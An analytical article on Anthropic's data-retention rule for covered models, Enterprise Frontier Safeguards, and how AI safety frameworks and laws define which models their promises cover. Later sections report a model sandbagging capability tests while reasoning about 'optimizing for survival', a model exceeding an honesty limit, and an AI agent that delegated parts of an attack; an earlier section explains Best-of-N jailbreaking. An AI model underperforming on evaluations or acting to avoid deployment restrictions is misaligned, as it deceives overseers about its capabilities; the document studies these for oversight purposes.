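Anthropic set the retention period at 30 days on every platform, but its companion help article, *Covered Models*, promised deletion after "at least 30 days", which makes 30 days a minimum. The difference matters to a business that has told its own clients when their data will be deleted.

In practice, the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored chats from its consumer plans and business chat app. The research firm Forrester described the rule as "overriding prior zero-retention agreements" in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That overstates the effect on customers who kept using older models, because their ZDR continued. A ZDR workspace, which is a subdivision of a customer's API account, could not use the new models until the customer turned retention on, so Anthropic did not start storing its data without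 asking.

Where the data sits depends on how the customer buys access:

| Route | Who holds the retained data | How the customer turns retention on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | For each workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | For each workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | In the customer's cloud settings |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | In the customer's cloud settings |
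| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic handles the data | By using a separate Azure subscription |

The two Amazon routes are easy to confuse, but only Bedrock keeps the data from Anthropic. In June, Anthropic wrote that data on Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment", which could suggest that the customer controls the storage. By July, Anthropic had changed the phrase to "stays in AWS".

Anthropic changed more important wording in the same revision of *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The June version barred employees from accessing conversations unless a conversation was "flagged for potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Under the July version, staff could not read conversations "by default", and human review could happen only through a controlled path, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm". The harm no longer had to be serious, and a flag became only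 one example of a reason for access. Both versions restricted review to a small group and promised a log of every access that reviewers could not alter, but Anthropic removed a sentence about tools that stopped reviewers from copying or exporting the data.

The exception to deletion also grew. In June, Anthropic could keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. The July version replaced the investigation with an automated flag. An automated system can flag a harmless chat by mistake, while an investigation suggests that someone decided the case deserved one. Both versions called longer retention "rare" without giving a figure. In November, the *Covered Models* article still referred to an investigation, so Anthropic's help articles were inconsistent about when it could keep data longer.

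Anthropic revised the policy in July and again in October, but both versions kept June 9 as the effective date. A customer who reads either version could easily mistake the newer wording for the original terms.

### What makes a model "covered"

Anthropic applies the rule only to models on a list it publishes, so outsiders can look up whether a model is covered. They can't work out whether the next one will be. By November, the list had six models: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (designated June 9), Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (August 31), and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (November 9).

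The definition behind the list is much less precise. A covered model has capabilities that "represent a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic mentions "capability thresholds" but gives no test or passing score. It also says it "may" designate a model that crosses them, so it could leave one off the list.

"Prior generations" is ambiguous as well. If it means the previous release, a model slightly better than Fable 5.2 would not qualify. If it means the models before June 2026, nearly every future model could qualify, including small and cheap ones once they match Fable 5. The six designations fit the second reading better, since Anthropic has covered each update to Mythos and Fable. On that reading, the share of a customer's work under the original promise will fall as the customer moves to newer models, even if its ZDR agreement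 stays the same.

Anthropic had reasons to avoid a fixed test. A score chosen in June might miss a dangerous ability nobody had thought to measure, and with a published list, customers don't have to interpret a test. But Anthropic could have kept its discretion and still promised to give notice before designating a model or to publish its reasons afterwards. Neither version of *Covered Models* includes either promise.

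### The case for retention and the case against

Anthropic's main argument for storing data is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its example is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

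1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

which is about 92% for 500 attempts. A filter that examines each request separately and then forgets it may see nothing remarkable in any of them. A system that can look back over the past month would find 500 nearly identical prompts.

Larger operations can also look harmless when each part is viewed separately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

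Misuse can come through a bank's account even when Anthropic has no reason to suspect the bank's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. An attacker with a bank's login would look like the bank until somebody noticed unusual behaviour. Monitoring could also catch an agent that goes beyond what an honest employee asked it to do.

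Customers still disliked the rule. Forlini quotes a consultant who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry "totally rejected it". The consultant spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, and his impression alone can't show how widespread the reaction was. Anthropic describes a milder response, saying that customers generally understood the value of retention but many found it hard to accept, especially in regulated industries.

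Some customers faced legal and contractual difficulties that had little to do with distrust. A business that lets a new supplier store data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. It may also hold privileged legal documents or drug safety reports that only certain people, not including Anthropic's reviewers, can lawfully see. Stored data also exposes a customer to court orders. The 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats exempted API customers with zero data retention, but Anthropic's 30-day rule lets it keep data longer if the law requires.

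The other objection was the risk to intellectual property that Nadella and Karp warned about in July. Rob Gregory, security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that the risk of anyone training a model on a business's data was "unacceptable". The retention rule did not change Anthropic's promise about training. But customers under ZDR had less need to rely on that promise, because Anthropic could not later train on data it had deleted.

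The safety argument is good, but it only shows that somebody, not necessarily Anthropic, has to keep the data for a while. Customers mostly objected to who held the data and who could read it, so a technical compromise was possible.

### The announcements from August to November

In its August 19 post on ZDR, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. The company did not name Anthropic, but said "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly compared the two companies.

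OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until the white paper appeared, outsiders could not check the central claim that the system could trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

Anthropic was working on a similar system. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, wrote the next day that monitoring would run on data in infrastructure that customers own, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. He added that Anthropic had been developing the system with more than 100 customers, so it was probably not just a response to OpenAI's post.

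Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirms. It also offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready, and later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it.

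This temporary offer is hard to reconcile with the argument for the June rule. If serious misuse is visible only in stored data, Anthropic cannot detect it among customers who use Fable without storage. Anthropic may have judged the risk acceptable for businesses it had vetted, especially since its filters on individual requests still applied. It was also under commercial pressure to keep those businesses.

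*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23, but Anthropic had announced the softer policy almost twelve weeks earlier. In November, EFS became more widely available, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described it on November 24 as entering public beta. The 30-day requirement still applied to customers without EFS or special permission.

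### What "no retention" means in each offer

Anthropic's documentation now calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Under Legacy ZDR, "not stored" means that nobody on the provider's side keeps the data and the customer doesn't have to keep it either. Under EFS ZDR, it means "not stored by Anthropic", because a sealed copy goes to the customer's own storage. OpenAI's preview involves a similar shift because Private Safety Processing, as Forlini observes, adds a storage element to ZDR.

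| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and responses | Who controls the keys | Who reviews alerts | What remains conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | No stored content to encrypt | Anthropic keeps classifier results | Approval; covered models need special permission |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | A small group of approved reviewers | Longer storage for flagged data or legal duties |
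| Anthropic, EFS ZDR | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | The customer's staff | Eligibility, setup and supported features |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer controls the storage | The customer sees full alerts; OpenAI sees their category and severity | Eligibility; flagged images of possible child abuse |
| OpenAI, storage on its own servers | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer | As above | Still in development in August |

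A customer's control of the encryption key does not stop automated systems from reading the content. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and has Anthropic use it. The cloud provider logs each use, so the customer can check what Anthropic does with the key, but Anthropic's automated systems still have to read the content to monitor it. OpenAI similarly promises that its personnel have no copy of the customer's keys, but says that automated systems can analyse the content.

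The companies also differ in what they do with an alert. Under EFS, Anthropic sends the customer a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and leaves the customer's staff to investigate. OpenAI also sends alerts to the customer, but uses the limited signal it receives to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share content in an appeal. This process protects the content, but a customer may have to give up some confidentiality to prove that an alert was false.

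In September, Anthropic wrote that EFS did not require human review by its own employees, which did not rule out such review. Pogorelec describes the November version in firmer terms, writing that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the content and that nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. By naming classifiers, this wording covers a use that the companies' usual promises about training leave open.

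The stronger protection depends on whether the customer turns on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review, each of which is optional. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. According to the request form for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, completing it does not guarantee access. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards. Microsoft Foundry was listed as a supported platform in September, but support was still pending in late November.

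Anthropic also promised that none of the optional parts would "change model behavior, API pricing, or rate limits". The promise does not mention features, and the December documentation lists several that customers lose. Under EFS ZDR, customers cannot submit new batches to the API or use Anthropic's service for hosting long-running agents. With covered models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, a feature that makes Claude answer in a fixed data format.

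One exception may undercut EFS more seriously. Under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", the documentation lets Anthropic keep flagged chats for up to two years "even with ZDR", and it does not exempt EFS ZDR. Read literally, this conflicts with Anthropic's statement that it keeps no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. The clause may be left over from the older arrangement, but a cautious customer would ask Anthropic to clarify this in the contract.

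### One customer with three workspaces

A hypothetical insurer uses the Claude API directly and has three workspaces, for claims, legal and engineering, all with Legacy ZDR. The engineers want to use Fable 5.2, but the API rejects their requests because their workspace does not retain data.

An administrator opens the data retention page in the Claude Console, selects the engineering workspace and chooses the standard 30-day option. Retention begins only after the administrator accepts Anthropic's additional terms. The claims and legal workspaces keep zero data retention (ZDR). If engineering used the account's Default Workspace, the insurer would need to create another workspace, because the default always follows the organisation's setting. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* limits this option to API customers with ZDR.

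Suppose the insurer's claims workspace sends 50,000 requests a month, legal's sends 10,000 and engineering's sends 40,000. Claims and legal still have ZDR, but it now covers 60% of requests, down from 100%. Engineering has lost it even for requests to older models, because Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace that can use a covered model. If only 15,000 of engineering's requests need Fable, the insurer can create a fourth workspace for those and leave the other 25,000 in the original one with ZDR on, which raises coverage to 85%.

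The division works only if employees follow it. If an engineer pastes a customer's medical claim into the Fable workspace while fixing a bug, that claim is kept for 30 days, whatever the setting in the claims workspace.

If Anthropic accepts the insurer for EFS, the engineers can use Fable without Anthropic storing their prompts. The insurer would have to set up cloud storage, pay for it and assign someone to investigate alerts. It would also hold a log of its prompts, which it may not have kept before, and a court could order it to hand that log over. A team that relies on overnight batches may prefer the 30-day rule, since those jobs would not run under EFS.

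## Which models do the safety promises cover?

Anthropic publishes a list of the models that its data-retention rule covers. Safety frameworks usually describe a type of model instead, often with the word "frontier", and the company decides which of its models fit. That discretion matters most when a safety document is missing. OpenAI and Google have each answered complaints about missing documents by arguing that the release did not require one.

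### Ways to define a class of models

Companies and lawmakers mostly use six tests, often in combination.

| Test | Who can check it | How a model can fall outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | The developer; outsiders can only estimate it unless the developer publishes details | It gained its abilities cheaply, or after training |
| The developer's revenue | Auditors and tax authorities, and the public if the company is listed | Its developer has plenty of investment but few sales |
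| Measured capability | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | The tests miss an ability, or nobody runs them |
| Comparison with earlier models | Anyone, if the earlier model is named and both are public | Each improvement is too small to count |
| Release status | Anyone can see the label | The company calls it "experimental" or keeps it in-house |
| The company's own designation | Anyone, if the company publishes a list | The company leaves it off |

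Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it was trained on. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most leading companies publish neither figure for their best models.

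Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which doesn't count toward training compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass on abilities using a fraction of the compute that trained the stronger model.

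A capability test avoids these problems because it applies to a model of any size. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought only that Astra might reach that level, but changed its assessment after more tests. A company has to test a model before it can apply a capability threshold, though, so it still needs another rule for deciding which models to test.

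Companies often define which models a promise covers by comparison with an earlier model. Suppose a company promises a new assessment whenever a model scores at least 20% better than its predecessor on some measure. Five successive updates could each improve the score by 15% without requiring an assessment, and the last would score about twice as high as the original model (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). A fixed baseline prevents this. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". "Clearly" is vague, but each later model is compared with Opus 4.5 rather than with its immediate predecessor.

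Anthropic's 2024 safety framework used compute to compare new models with earlier ones. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both raw computing power and the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both would meet the threshold. The framework also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, which partly addressed the weakness of counting compute. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal figures to check either condition.

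### Thresholds in law

The main laws on frontier AI use numbers, which a company cannot easily reinterpret after a release.

| Law | Model threshold | Revenue threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | More than $500 million in the previous year for the fullest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
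| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Any developer of a model above the compute threshold has some transparency duties, but only developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, is above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product could therefore train a very powerful model without having to publish a framework.

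The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, regardless of their revenue. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

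The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and exceeding it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

### The definitions in company frameworks

The companies' own definitions rely more on judgment. Google's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was still the newest edition on September 23, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's and Meta's date from 2025.

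| Company | Models covered | Models used only inside the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "All publicly deployed models", in its regular risk reports | Those it determines pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
| Google | Models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models" | Reviewed for high-risk uses, once a model has reached certain thresholds |
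| OpenAI | Frontier models it plans to release, and some updates | Agents that substantially advance the capability frontier |
| Meta | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models | Covered during development |

Google and Meta use different baselines to decide which models their safety promises cover. Google compares a model with Google's other models, so its best model always qualifies, even if competitors are far ahead. Meta's 2025 definition compares a model with the most advanced ones anywhere, so Meta's best model could be excluded for being slightly worse than a competitor's, even if it could still do serious harm. The definition in the 2023 White House pledge had a similar gap.

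Google's baseline also rises over time, so a small model that matches last year's flagship may no longer be "near" this year's, even though it is just as dangerous as the flagship was. Google says it "may" check whether non-frontier models need a full assessment, but it does not commit to doing so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives examples of frontier models instead of a test for identifying them. It covers minor updates and distilled models only if they show unexpectedly large gains in capability. Read literally, this wording leaves out an update whose large gains OpenAI expected. OpenAI may replace it, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

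Anthropic has the broadest definition for released models, because it doesn't require them to be "frontier" models. However, a new model could go almost seven months without being covered by a report. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and each covers the models deployed on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date isn't covered until the next report. Anthropic promises an earlier analysis only if it determines that the new model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

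### What counts as deployment

Many promises apply only when a company deploys a model, so a company can avoid them by using the model internally. Google defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, and promises to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the first such release. It makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

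Limited releases now include some of the most powerful models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google was giving Gemini 4 Argon a limited release instead of a public one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, assesses the model against the company's framework. Whether the framework required that assessment before the limited release depends on whether Google considered the release low-risk.

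Google's promises are weaker for internal use. It requires safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a model from helping with weapons, only for external deployment. OpenAI draws a similar line for biological and chemical risks, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post. A reasonable argument for this is that a company's own staff are few and easier to supervise than the public. The argument is less convincing for a model that might undermine human control or speed up AI research, because such a model could cause harm without leaving the company.

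Google promises to review high-risk internal deployments in advance if the model has reached certain capability thresholds. It defines these deployments as uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. But Google promises to assess whether a model has reached those thresholds only before *external* deployment. It may well test internal models earlier, since it says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but the framework doesn't clearly require it to.

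In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that addresses legal requirements, the company applies its risk processes to "covered models" deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The internal cases concern models that might get around human oversight. (These are different from the "covered models" in Anthropic's retention rule.)

Anthropic includes an internal model in its risk reports if it determines that the model could pose risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research well beyond those already reported. At a minimum, this includes any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also promises an early analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks. This deadline is loose because the 30 days don't start when staff begin using the model, and Anthropic sets no deadline for making the determination.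 Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the coverage of unreleased models.

These clauses may soon matter more. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If Anthropic continues to train and use new models during the pause, promises that depend on public release will not apply to them.

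California's SB 53 also treats internal models differently from released ones. It requires a public transparency report when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others. For internal use, large developers instead have to send the state regular summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are AI companies' main way of showing what safety testing they have done.

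The day after the release, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of past releases included o3-mini, a small and cheap model, so OpenAI had not previously limited the phrase to its largest models. They also included deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card for deep research weeks after launching it, which suggests that "with" did not mean "at the same time as".

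In May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it gave a fuller defence of releasing the model without a system card. It published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page, and argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with AI and was less intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had released two days after GPT-4.1. This is a fair argument that GPT-4.1 added little danger. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, which did have a system card, and nobody outside OpenAI could have told from the published promise which of the two models required one.

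### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model and without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Fortune reported on April 9 that the card was still missing and described this as an apparent violation of promises to governments. A Google spokesperson told Fortune, as they had a week earlier, that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming".

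Google also said that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available, and that it uses experimental releases to collect feedback before then. It published the first card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and before the model became generally available in June. Google therefore met its own deadline, but the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce the harm someone could do with it.

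Under Google's 2026 framework, the label would not affect testing, because any release outside the company counts as external deployment. But the framework's section on disclosures includes no promise to publish a model card. There, Google says it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and "may" consider sharing it with other organisations.

### Deep Think and the question of what is a new model

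On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses more computing power on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

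Google's framework at the time promised further evaluation if an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google had published those evaluations in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

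A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The Midas Project objected that the updated Deep Think seemed to have been running on this new model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's "technical foundation", which supports this reading.

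Comparing the two benchmark scores exaggerates the change, because one is for Deep Think and the other is for a model in its ordinary mode. Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think, so the increase between versions is about 40 percentage points instead of 53, which is still large. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so much of the improvement probably came from a better underlying model.

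A high score on abstract puzzles doesn't make a model dangerous, and Google may have been right that the update was safe. But the promise depended on an increase in performance, which had plainly happened, so Google's second answer is better than its first. If Google ran suitable evaluations before the launch, it may have kept the promise, which did not clearly require it to publish them. However, Google had previously documented this mode separately, in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

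Two months later, version 3.1 of the framework gave Google more discretion. An updated model now needs a full assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google could now accept that Deep Think had improved enormously and still decide that it didn't need a full assessment. The framework also treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and only Google knows which of its models share one.

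### Four invented models

Consider a company with annual revenue of $2 billion that sells in California and the EU. Suppose it has also adopted Google's promise to assess models before release and Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports. It has four models, all invented for illustration:

- The flagship took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is open to the public.
- The small model is distilled from the flagship, took 5 × 10^24 operations and is also public. It knows nearly as much biology as the flagship but is much weaker overall.
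- The preview is the flagship with more training, which greatly improved its reasoning. The public can use it under an "experimental" label.
- The research agent took 4 × 10^26 operations. It runs large-scale AI research without supervision and never leaves the company.

| Model | California: public transparency report | EU: systemic-risk duties | Google's wording: assessment before release | Anthropic's wording: risk report |
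| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small model | No | Only if the Commission designates it | Probably not | Yes |
| Preview | Yes, if the changes are substantial | Yes | Only if the company believes the gains could undermine its earlier safety case | Yes |
| Research agent | No, but the state receives risk summaries | Generally not before it goes on the market | No | Yes |

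The small model is the hardest to cover under most of these definitions. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would care about its knowledge of biology, but the compute thresholds count only operations, and Google's wording refers to *general* capabilities. Anthropic's wording covers the model simply because it is public.

Anthropic's wording covers all four models, but a report published months after release can't stop a dangerous launch. Google's wording clearly requires an assessment only for the flagship, but Google must complete it before the public gets access. A customer deciding whether to trust the small model would prefer Anthropic's definition, while someone worried about the next flagship might prefer Google's deadline.

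## When do conditional safety promises take effect?

A safety framework can cover a model without yet requiring the company to do anything. Most promised safeguards are conditional. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must add certain protections before going further. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that every policy in its original 2024 review used capability thresholds.

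Conditional safety promises make sense because strict safeguards are expensive and weak models don't need them. Such promises also let people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive agree in advance on what to do when one does.

Stelling and colleagues describe a complete if-then promise as one that pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and a company that can't achieve this should pause. For example, a company might promise that once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, its filters must block 99% of requests for help with attacks. Real frameworks often leave the safeguard requirement incomplete, because companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying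 them in advance.

### How "and" narrows a duty

Suppose a company promises a safeguard for every model with advanced hacking skills, and six of its ten models have them. The company then limits the promise to models that can also work alone for days. If four of the ten can do that, the promise now covers at most four models. It may cover none, because those four might be the ones without advanced hacking skills.

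In general, if a share *a* of models meets one condition and a share *b* meets the other, the share that meets both lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*)

If 60% of models have one ability and 40% have another, a promise that applies only to models with both covers between 0 and 40% of them. If the two abilities were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, but abilities tend to improve together, so the real share would probably be nearer 40%. Adding a condition may leave a promise's coverage unchanged, but it can never extend the promise to more models.

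"Or" has the opposite effect, so a promise that covered models with either ability would apply to between 60% and 100% of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "or" to define "High" cybersecurity capability, the lower of its two danger levels. A model qualifies if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

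### Who measures the condition

Even a single numerical condition leaves room for error. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that lies in more than 50% of test questions. Its new model has a true rate of 55%, but the measured rate varies around that figure with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 points. The company misses the trigger if the result is at or below 50%, which is one standard deviation too low:

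Φ((50 − 55) / 5) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16

Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The company therefore has about a 16% chance of releasing a model it promised to hold back, even if it tests honestly.

Chance alone produces a standard deviation of roughly 5 points on a test of 100 independent questions. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 1.6 points, and the probability of a miss would fall below 0.1%. More questions would not correct a systematic error, though, such as instructions that make the model behave unusually well during the test.

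The rule for repeated tests matters just as much. If the company runs the 100-question test three times and relies on the lowest result, the chance of a miss rises to 1 − 0.84^3, or about 40%. If it instead treats any result above 50% as crossing the threshold, the chance falls to about 0.4%. A promise that gives only the 50% figure allows either rule. The company could also act at 45% as a safety margin, which would cut the chance of a miss on a single test to about 2%. But half the time, it would then hold back a model with a true rate of 45%.

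Errors accumulate when a promise has several conditions. If a model meets two conditions and the company has an independent 16% chance of failing to detect each, it will miss at least one 29% of the time, and a single miss is enough to keep the promise from taking effect.

OpenAI does most of the measuring itself. Its staff run automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the company's framework, this decision reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI considers it necessary and suitable testers are available.

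People who decide whether their company's model has reached the threshold face pressure to find that it hasn't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure still came from the promise itself, because the more burdensome a promise becomes once triggered, the more a company gains by deciding that a model hasn't triggered it.

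A model can also distort a test by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about its capabilities. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. To account for sandbagging, OpenAI's framework calls for either a test that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

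### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a promise much like the invented one. In its August 2025 safety framework, it set a limit on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to lie and checks its statements against what it otherwise treats as true. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Measurement error can't plausibly explain this, since the score would be more than four standard deviations above the limit even if the standard deviation were 5 points. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

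This argument has some merit, since MASK tests what a model asserts under pressure and a programmer mostly wants working code. But a coding model also reports on its own work, and one that falsely claims to have fixed a security flaw could do a lot of damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on a user's behalf. If xAI thought the benchmark suited only general-purpose models, it could have included that condition in the framework. Instead, xAI added it after a model had failed the test, which narrowed the commitment to exclude coding models.

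xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold. The threshold is a maximum rate of lying, so the figure makes sense there only as a *dishonesty* rate, and "honesty" is almost certainly a slip. The difference matters, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time could have lied in as many as 51% of cases and exceeded the limit.

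A dishonesty rate of 49% only just satisfies the promise. If the measurement had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and every true rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be about a 42% chance that the model's true rate was above 50%. The limit is also lenient, because a model can comply while lying in almost half of the cases designed to tempt it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" rating

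On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

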